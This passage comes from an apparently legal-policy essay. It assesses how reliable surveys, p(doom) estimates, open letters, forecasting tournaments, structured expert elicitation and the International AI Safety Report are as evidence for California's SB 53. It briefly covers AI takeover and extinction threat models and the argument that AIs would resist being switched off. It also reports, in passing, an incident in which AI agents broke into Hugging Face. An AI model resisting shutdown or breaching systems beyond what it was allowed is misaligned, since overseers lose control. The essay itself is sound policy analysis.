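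The most extreme example comes from an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023). They asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction, but first showed some of them the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. That group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied that nobody had repeated the result as far as she knew. She added that somebody who means 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other rare risks, also gave slightly higher estimates than the rest.

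Those replies are reasonable, and all four wordings produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. A state can fairly rely on the claim that the typical researcher who answered did not treat the risk as negligible, but it should not rely on the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent. The median is the middle of the list, which here is 5 percent. The mean is the total divided by ten, or 18.4 percent. The two highest answers make up about three-quarters of the total, so the mean mostly reflects two people. Without the 90 percent answer, the mean would fall to 10.4 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent.

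The 2023 answers were distributed in much the same way. Many people gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent without moving the median.

Forecasters sometimes use a third method, which averages the estimates as log odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each person's odds, averages them and converts the result back into a probability. For the ten researchers this gives about 5.8 percent. One drawback is that extremely low answers have as much influence as extremely high ones. If the most optimistic researcher had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the result would have dropped to about 3 percent, although the mean would barely have changed. The method also can't handle an answer of exactly zero, because zero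 has no logarithm.

None of these figures is the true risk. The median best describes what a typical respondent thinks. The mean suits a legislator who wants to know the expected danger and considers every respondent equally likely to be right, since a few people predicting disaster should then count for a lot. A committee that reports only the mean will look as if it wanted the bigger number. Reporting only the median, as a developer might, hides that many researchers are seriously worried. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction is more informative than either average. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart put it at between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, in the peer-reviewed version of the survey.

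### The survey taken in December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the 2023 figures are out of date as evidence of current opinion. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

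The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

The higher median doesn't show that researchers' fears doubled, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their minds. In the combined results, 51 percent of answers were at or above 10, so about two dozen lower answers would have brought the median back below 10. The mean rose by only about two points, and a lower response rate may have changed who took part.

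The data were already 21 months old at publication and predate the Hugging Face attack. They may also miss the people who know most about the models that SB 53 covers. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used to find its respondents. (A legislature should check even the publisher's own description. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the same group's 2023 survey was much larger.)

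### The people who didn't reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not respond. One reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have given lower estimates of the risk if they had.

AI Impacts has several replies to the concern about selection bias. It paid respondents about $50 each, and its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that questions about extinction were coming. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, which suggests that few quit because they objected to the questions. Only about 10 percent had a particular interest in the social effects of superhuman machines, so safety activists probably made up no more than about that share. The most convincing reply is that the median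 estimate was also 5 percent among respondents who had given those effects little or very little thought.

This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but a weaker one to the problem of indifference, because an engineer who thinks the future of AI is a subject for pundits would ignore the email whatever it paid. The group compared respondents with non-respondents on some characteristics. Women were about a third less likely than average to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were also less likely to reply but gave higher risk estimates. These known distortions partly cancel out, but the effect of any unmeasured differences is unknown.

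A state can avoid the problem of nonresponse by claiming only that the concern is not confined to a few eccentrics. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 38 percent, or a little over 1,000, put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Even if everyone who ignored the email thought the chance was zero, those thousand would still be between 5 and 6 percent of the published researchers whom AI Impacts reached.

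Other samples are much worse. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked almost the same question of 89 people attending a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk. The median answer was about 50 percent beforehand and 70 percent afterward, compared with 5 percent among the researchers in 2023. The attendees had chosen to be there, only ten of them rated their knowledge as expert-level, and the question included the assumption that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. The paper includes these details, but a press release might omit them.

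Small surveys are also imprecise. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 percent of 103 researchers questioned by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, the true figure could be almost ten points higher or lower.

### Whether building AI makes someone good at forecasting it

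AI researchers know how models work, but predicting a catastrophe also requires some knowledge of terrorists, governments, power grids and the history of earlier technologies. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. They also found that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. This is evidence against the charge that activism skewed the survey, but it also makes it hard to say what expertise went into the estimate.

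For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading AI conference, to find out what they had read, and 111 replied. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. It is one of the basic arguments for expecting an AI to resist control. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least worried.

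The skeptics may doubt the risk because they haven't studied it, as the state might conclude, but people who already find the arguments silly also have little reason to read about them. The survey can't show whether the skepticism or the lack of reading came first. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with everyday machine learning methods, so the developer could dismiss their views in the same way. The sample is small, and most of its safety researchers, about a tenth of the total, came from the fellowship program where Field worked.

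His results are still useful to a legislature. About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, so a legislature that counted each expert as either worried or skeptical would get the numbers wrong. Anyone citing the paper should use its table of results rather than its abstract, because the abstract's claim that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence contradicts the table.

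### The 2022 tournament

If researchers aren't trained forecasters, we can ask people who are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, brought together 89 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier prediction contests) and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants made forecasts, debated them in teams for months and could win prizes for persuading each other.

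The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade magazine article, later gave the tournament's extinction result as "near 3 per cent," omitting the superforecasters' estimate.

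The institute then tried to find out why nobody had changed their forecasts. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, and had them read each other's arguments and look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median probability given for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the skeptics, and neither group changed its forecast much after weeks of discussion. The best question they found was whether independent testers would detect dangerous abilities in AI systems. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one point.

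The skeptics and the worried group disagreed less about the next few years than about how the world generally works. The skeptics thought that large changes usually come slowly and that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The worried group thought that creating something smarter than people was itself extraordinary. The two groups gave surprisingly close probabilities, 30 and 40 percent, for some severe harm from AI within a thousand years. More hearings would probably not have produced agreement, so a legislature that waited for its experts to agree could wait a very long time.

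By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The experts did better on AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the short-term questions. People who had forecast well were also not noticeably more or less worried about extinction, so the track record does not show a judge whom to believe. It does undercut the claim that a court should prefer the superforecasters' low figure because they are proven forecasters, since they did worse than the experts on AI.

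### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the 2022 pattern has partly reversed. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when panelists expect an AI model to succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These forecasts are not direct evidence about the risk of catastrophe, but a developer can no longer assume that professional forecasters expect slower progress than experts do.

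Panels like this also forecast whether political events will happen by a given date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Anyone will be able to check that forecast by 2040, which makes it better evidence than an estimate with no deadline. But the forecast assumes rapid progress, and a legislative finding that omitted this condition would be false.

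The panel's organizers have already made one mistake of this kind. They asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report originally presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after a critic objected. The two differ because an expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23 percent of the panel to say that it has.

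### Guesses about something that has never happened

The most serious problem is that no one knows how large the error in forecasts of human extinction usually is, and even perfect sampling and skilled forecasters would not fix this. A weather forecaster can look back at a thousand days given a 10 percent chance of rain and count the wet ones, but nobody can check a 10 percent chance of human extinction this way.

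AI Impacts concedes most of this and recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. It argues that the survey still disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. It adds that a legislature has to guess anyway, because leaving AI unregulated also assumes something about the future. The second point is persuasive as advice to lawmakers but has less force in a First Amendment case, where the Constitution already determines who wins if both sides are guessing.

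Agreement makes a forecast more reliable only if the forecasters reached it independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the 2023 question. The median was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among people. But models learn from much of the same text, including articles about these surveys, so they may largely be repeating what people have already written rather than giving 241 independent opinions.

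### How courts examine surveys

Judges see many surveys in trademark cases, where a company may try to prove that shoppers confuse two brands. Judges who follow the Federal Judicial Center's guidance check whether the survey covered the right population, whether the sample represented it, whether the questions were clear and not leading, and whether qualified and objective people collected the answers and analyzed and reported them properly. In the Ninth Circuit, technical flaws usually reduce a survey's weight rather than keep it out of evidence.

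AI Impacts does fairly well on most of this. Its researchers tested the questions in advance by having people think aloud as they answered, wrote several versions, published the full questionnaire and disclosed the weaknesses. They were not working for a party to a lawsuit. An opponent would point out that the group has ties to people who worry about AI risk. Grace accepts that it is reasonable to ask about funding, but says much of the money goes to paying respondents, to reduce the bias that critics suspect.

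The obvious weakness is the low response rate. Federal statistical standards call for an analysis of non-response whenever fewer than 80 percent of people reply, and AI Impacts got 15 percent and then 10 percent. AI Impacts correctly points out that large surveys of specialists often do no better, but a low rate is still a reason for caution.

Choosing whom to survey is harder. Researchers who publish at leading AI conferences are the right people to ask whether models will become more capable. But a biologist may know more about whether a chatbot's instructions could lead to a working weapon, and a utility engineer may know more about whether a cyberattack could black out a city.

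A survey of AI researchers is only indirect evidence of whether AI is dangerous, and no lawyer can cross-examine 2,778 anonymous people about their reasons. A trademark survey is direct evidence when the legal question is whether shoppers are confused, because the court needs to know what shoppers think.

### Why the expert-testimony rules don't bind a legislature

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a judge must exclude expert testimony that does not rest on reliable methods. Judges consider whether the method can be tested, how often it errs, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether the field accepts it. A forecast of extinction has no known error rate and might well fail this test.

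But those rules govern evidence in court. A legislature can hear from anyone, including people a judge would not allow to testify as experts, and a law is not invalid because a committee relied on a survey that could not have passed the *Daubert* test for expert evidence. When the state submits that survey to a judge as part of the legislative record, it is mainly showing what lawmakers knew when they voted.

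The rules of evidence do apply if the state hires an expert to testify in court that the survey proves AI is dangerous, because that expert must satisfy Rule 702. A judge applying intermediate or strict scrutiny may also use the *Daubert* questions to decide how much weight to give the legislature's evidence. A state that expects such review should choose its evidence carefully, even though the rules don't apply at the legislative hearing.

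### What a state can use a survey to prove

Surveys are good evidence that experts disagree and that many of them take the risk of catastrophe seriously. That is more than enough for rational-basis review. Under *Turner*, a survey helps show that the legislature did not invent the danger, but it is not sufficient alone because the respondents gave numbers without reasons. It would help even less under *Brown*.

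The same survey could hurt the state under *Zauderer*, where expert opinion is itself the fact at issue, because the wide spread of answers would be the developer's best evidence. A legislature that cites a survey in its findings to justify one part of a law may give its opponents evidence against another part.

These surveys also don't measure the harm that SB 53 describes. The state can argue that the estimated chance of AI wiping out humanity is a minimum for the chance of it killing more than 50 people. That works for extinction but not for disempowerment, which might involve no single deadly incident, and most of the estimates have no date. The expert study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers only 2025 to 2030, but it defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

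A legislature could commission a better survey for a modest sum. It could ask biologists and security specialists, as well as AI researchers, how likely a frontier model is to contribute to an incident above the law's threshold within five years. It could pay extra to reach a random sample of those who ignored the first invitation and check whether their answers differ from those of the people who responded. It should also ask whether the law would help, since researchers disagree about what to do. In the December 2024 survey, 34 percent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI progress went faster, 34 percent if it went slower, and 29 percent if it stayed at its current speed.

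## Using signed statements and individual probability estimates in a legislative record

Survey respondents are anonymous, so a committee can't ask them what they meant, but it can ask named experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. Both have signed public statements about the danger, and Hinton and many others have published estimates of the probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom). Legislators can easily include this material in a finding because the names are impressive and the text is short. But a signature shows only that someone endorsed a statement's wording, and an estimate only what someone believed at the time.

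### What the signers endorsed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

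The signers gave no probability or date, did not explain how extinction might happen and did not ask for any law. The press release's headline was stronger, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War." A committee should quote the signed sentence rather than the headline, which was not part of what they signed.

The signers of the October 22, 2025 superintelligence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely, and "strong public buy-in." Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by the political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI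 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signers.

Prince Harry and Hinton are equally entitled to an opinion on how much risk people should accept, but Prince Harry's signature is not evidence of how large the risk is. The signers did not say when superintelligence would arrive or how likely it was to kill anyone. They disagreed about what they had asked for. Max Tegmark, who heads the organization behind the statement, said that experts "want to ban it," while Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." The demand for consensus also favors supporters of the prohibition, which would continue if experts stayed divided.

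The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026 carries more weight on technical matters because its signers work at AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers saw "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

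*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy made on the first day, includes the comments that seventy signers added. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. A developer could quote his comment against a mandatory law.

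The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, supported the letter and described its phrase "address emerging risks" as "maximally ambiguous on purpose." A legislature could therefore accurately write that the 1,200 insiders who signed saw a real risk of losing control and wanted the option to slow down, but it would be false to write that they expect a catastrophe.

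A developer's lawyer might point out that, by one count that thezvi reprinted, the signers made up only about 4 percent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That figure doesn't show what the other 96 percent thought. Some may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter. The list also has weaknesses as evidence of expertise, because on the first day 267 of its 1,134 signers were anonymous and the named ones included recruiters and sales staff.

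### How this material has entered lawmaking

A Senate subcommittee took up the extinction warnings two months after the 2023 statement. Its three witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had all signed the statement. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), subcommittee chairman Richard Blumenthal described their written testimony as "objective, fact-based" and noted that many other experts had also mentioned human extinction. He wanted the hearing to help senators "write real laws, enforceable laws."

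Amodei's testimony was more useful to the senators than his signature. He discussed biology rather than extinction, a subject Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. A senator could ask which steps, and how much a model helped with them. Blumenthal also said that several witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers within about two years. That period ended in 2025, so a developer could now ask whether they were right. The panel included no skeptic, which was its main weakness.

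The Senate heard from skeptics in December 2023 at a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios." Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by recalling a letter from earlier that year in which scientists and technology leaders asked for a six-month pause in AI development (Schumer, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He then asked everyone for their p(doom), or probability of doom. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), the answers were "all over the place," and some people declined to give one. Because that account came from unnamed participants, nobody can trace a number to the person who gave it or check what that person meant by doom.

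The written statements are better evidence. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar urged lawmakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims." Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, wrote in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that he could see no plausible path to human extinction. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems would fail to expose or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it would gain the means at less than 1 in 100. He multiplied these to get 1 in 10 million over a century.

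Ng said the calculation was hypothetical and rested on debatable assumptions, so a developer who cited it as a measured risk would be misusing it. If each of his three guesses were ten times too low, the answer would be 1 in 10,000. He supported the first guess partly by writing that advanced systems already knew they should obey the law and avoid harm, a claim that became harder to believe after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But he showed his steps, so a senator could challenge any of them.

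Eminent scientists also took opposite sides on SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell wrote to the state's leaders in support, while Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." The scientists had not supplied that analysis. Newsom asked a group of experts to study the question, and SB 53's findings cite their report.

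Legislators can also undermine their own laws by borrowing the language of a letter. In September 2026, five sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California safety laws urged AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called coordinated pacing "likely the only" kind of mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. A developer would then ask why the state needs to impose reporting duties. California could reply that five legislators do not speak for three legislatures, that they also wrote that pacing was no replacement for government action, and that a law can reduce a risk without eliminating it. The statement also came after the laws had passed, so it was not in the record when legislators voted.

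### Using a signature against the signer's company

A signature is probably most useful to a state when the signer's own company sues it. The rules of evidence generally let one side use the other side's statements against it. If OpenAI told a court that catastrophic risk was imaginary, California could cite the statement Sam Altman signed in 2023. It could do the same to xAI, because Elon Musk signed the pause letter that Schumer mentioned. A company could answer that its chief executive had signed in a personal capacity, but that answer would be weaker for the 2026 letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed as companies.

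The company would still have a good argument about the law itself. Somebody can think extinction should be a global priority and also think that California's reporting rules are useless. (Whether signers have a financial reason to exaggerate the danger is a separate question.)

### Why the published numbers don't line up

The estimates below come from each person's public remarks. Ng's is from his Senate statement. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the estimate by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hinton gave his on BBC radio and Amodei at a conference. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, posted his online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, stated his view in *Time* but gave no number.

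| Person and date | Estimate | Event | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, December 2023 | 1 in 10 million | Human extinction after an AI takeover | 100 years |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | About 30 years |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building AI that makes human labor obsolete |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | Same |
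| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | Above 80% | "Doom," with no definition | None given |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | "The most likely result" | Everyone on Earth dies | None given, but assumes somebody builds superhuman AI under roughly current conditions |

Christiano's two answers, given on the same day, differ by 26 points because people can survive in a future that has gone permanently wrong. A lawyer could quote either as his p(doom). Both assume that somebody builds extremely powerful AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes the overall chance of extinction this century from the chance once such AI exists. If there were a 50 percent chance that anyone would build it, and no danger otherwise, Christiano's 20 percent would become an overall chance of 10 percent.

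Amodei's 25 percent can't be compared with either figure, because things could go "really, really badly" without killing most people. Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population, whereas SB 53 uses it for an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. No one in the table estimated the chance of an incident that meets the SB 53 definition.

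Some of the disagreement is real. Hinton and Ng both estimated the chance of extinction, and Hinton's lower figure is a million times Ng's, although Ng allowed more time and considered only one route to it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, described experts as split between those who see a 2 to 20 percent chance of AI destroying civilization and those who see 90 percent or more. He said officials would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed in that way (thezvi). This is a strong argument for acting on the low estimates too, but his description leaves out people like Ng. The comparison is also imperfect because engineers have a long history of bridges to learn from.

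A personal estimate can go out of date quickly. In 2023 Hendrycks said his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. ChatGPT came out in between, and changing his mind was reasonable if he had learned something. But a committee that used his older number in 2023 would have understated his view by a factor of about four, and the newer number is now three years old. A committee should ask each expert for a current estimate and ask what would change it.

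Within a day or so of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, revised his probabilities for how the world would handle AI, largely because of the letter. He called them "just my guesses." A record that cited the letter and his new figures as separate evidence would count some of the same evidence twice.

### The expert's say-so

A developer challenging these estimates would cite *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician, developed lung cancer after working with transformers whose fluid contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. His experts blamed the PCBs, relying partly on tests in which scientists injected infant mice with huge doses. The trial judge excluded their testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data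 "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert," meaning the expert's say-so. He added that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the studies' findings and the expert's conclusion.

A p(doom) figure given on its own is an extreme example of relying on an expert's say-so, because there may be no data behind it. Each number Ng multiplied is also his own say-so, although his calculation looks more rigorous.

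The state would reply that *Joiner*, like *Daubert*, doesn't bind a legislature, which may act on informed opinion. But a judge applying *Turner* will still want to know the reasons behind an expert's estimate, so a page of Hinton's reasoning would help the state more than his percentage.

### Structured expert elicitation

Structured expert elicitation is a better way for regulators to estimate the probability of a rare event than informally polling a group. The organizers define the event precisely, choose experts by a published procedure and give them all the same evidence. Each expert then answers privately and explains the reasons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used panels of this kind for a 1990 study of severe accidents at five power plants. The experts estimated particular steps in an accident, such as how much pressure a containment building could take before it failed, rather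 than guessing the overall chance of a meltdown. Analysts then combined the estimates.

In 2006, a contractor for the Environmental Protection Agency interviewed 12 experts about how many deaths fine soot particles cause. The agency published each expert's answers separately, so readers could see how much the experts disagreed.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who prove accurate. American and European regulators used it in the 1990s to study how radioactive material would spread after a nuclear accident.

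1. The analyst writes the questions that matter and adds ten or twenty test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The expert should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below the low number, a 50 percent chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95 percent chance that it lies below the high one.
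3. The analyst scores accuracy. Over 20 test questions, the truth should fall below the low number about once, above the high number about once, and about nine times in each range between. A statistical test turns any mismatch into a score from 0 to 1.
4. The analyst also scores how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be accurate by giving uselessly wide ones.
5. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst takes a weighted average of what the others expect.

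Suppose the numbers of true answers in Alice's four ranges are 1, 10, 8 and 1. This is almost ideal, so her accuracy score is about 0.97. Bob's numbers are 3, 6, 7 and 4. His ranges missed seven answers when they should have missed two, so his score is about 0.03. Even if his narrower ranges give him twice Alice's score in step 4, she gets about 95 percent of the combined weight. If she expects a safeguard to fail in 2 percent of attacks and he expects 40 percent, the combined estimate is about 4 percent, compared with a plain average of 21 percent.

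A cutoff of 0.05 would remove Bob entirely. That is a serious drawback for a legislature, which needs to know about dissent, so a committee using the method should also publish every expert's answers, as the Environmental Protection Agency did. In 2008, Robert Clemen questioned whether the weighting beats a plain average on questions not used to set the weights. Later tests by Abigail Colson and Cooke found that it usually does.

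### The shortage of test questions for AI

The nuclear analysts could test their experts on experiments in which scientists had released a harmless gas and measured where it went, because a radioactive cloud drifts in much the same way. Nobody has a similar harmless experiment, with a known result, for testing experts on AI catastrophe.

Testing how well experts predict AI benchmark scores may not show who is good at predicting disasters. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had little to do with how much people feared extinction. Twenty questions are also too few to show whether an expert is reliable about very small probabilities, because checking whether events rated at 1 in 1,000 happen that often would take thousands of comparable cases. A biologist, a security engineer and a machine learning researcher would each need different questions, which would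 make their scores hard to compare.

The method is more promising for the separate steps of a forecast. Before a testing group publishes its results, an analyst could ask experts how often attackers will get past a model's safeguards, or how many untrained volunteers will complete a laboratory task with its help. The experts' scores would be a good basis for weighting their answers about the next model. Ng asked for something similar when he urged Congress to fund agencies to list the steps toward each disaster and estimate the odds. There would still be few test questions for steps that depend on terrorists or on a model's behavior outside the laboratory. For those steps, a committee could only publish the range of answers and the reasons behind them.

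## Relying on international scientific assessments: the AI reports and the climate precedent

A scientific assessment has to cite research for its claims and respond to reviewers who disagree, so a judge can check its reasoning, which is impossible with a forecast that gives only a percentage. Judges have relied on climate assessments for almost twenty years. A state defending an AI law will want a judge to treat the International AI Safety Report the same way, and a developer will reply that the evidence on AI is far weaker than the evidence behind climate science.

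### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report in response, and Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

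More than 30 writers, mostly from universities, research institutes and nonprofits, worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then went to an advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, civil society organizations, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI is not on the report's list of reviewers. The writers made changes where they thought the comments justified them.

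Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of the advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. But governments did not nominate the writers or approve the text. The writers had "full discretion" over it and made no policy recommendations. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any supporting government.

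The description of the process omits how the writers were chosen. A developer's lawyer would ask about this, because Bengio has signed several public warnings about AI. The state could respond by pointing to Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser. Both are Princeton computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive slowly.

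The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. A state therefore can't present the 2026 edition as accepted by the federal government. A developer might tell a court that the federal government has rejected the findings, but that would be an exaggeration, because a government can decline to endorse a document without disputing anything in it.

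### What the 2026 edition reports

The evidence is strongest on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI had carried out alone from start to finish. They also couldn't tell whether AI had made attacks more common overall, since better detection could explain some of the increase.

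A legislature should quote the chapters rather than the summary. The summary credits an AI agent with finding 77 percent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software." According to the chapter, competition organizers had planted those vulnerabilities, although the agent also found some they had not planted.

On biological weapons, the report describes a study in which an OpenAI model did better than 94 percent of experts at fixing problems in virology laboratory procedures. In another study, people using a model without safeguards did substantially better at harmless tasks that resemble steps toward a weapon than people using only the internet. Earlier studies of this kind had found little or no effect, but they were small and tested weaker models. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. According to the report,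 it was still very uncertain how much the danger had grown, since an attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

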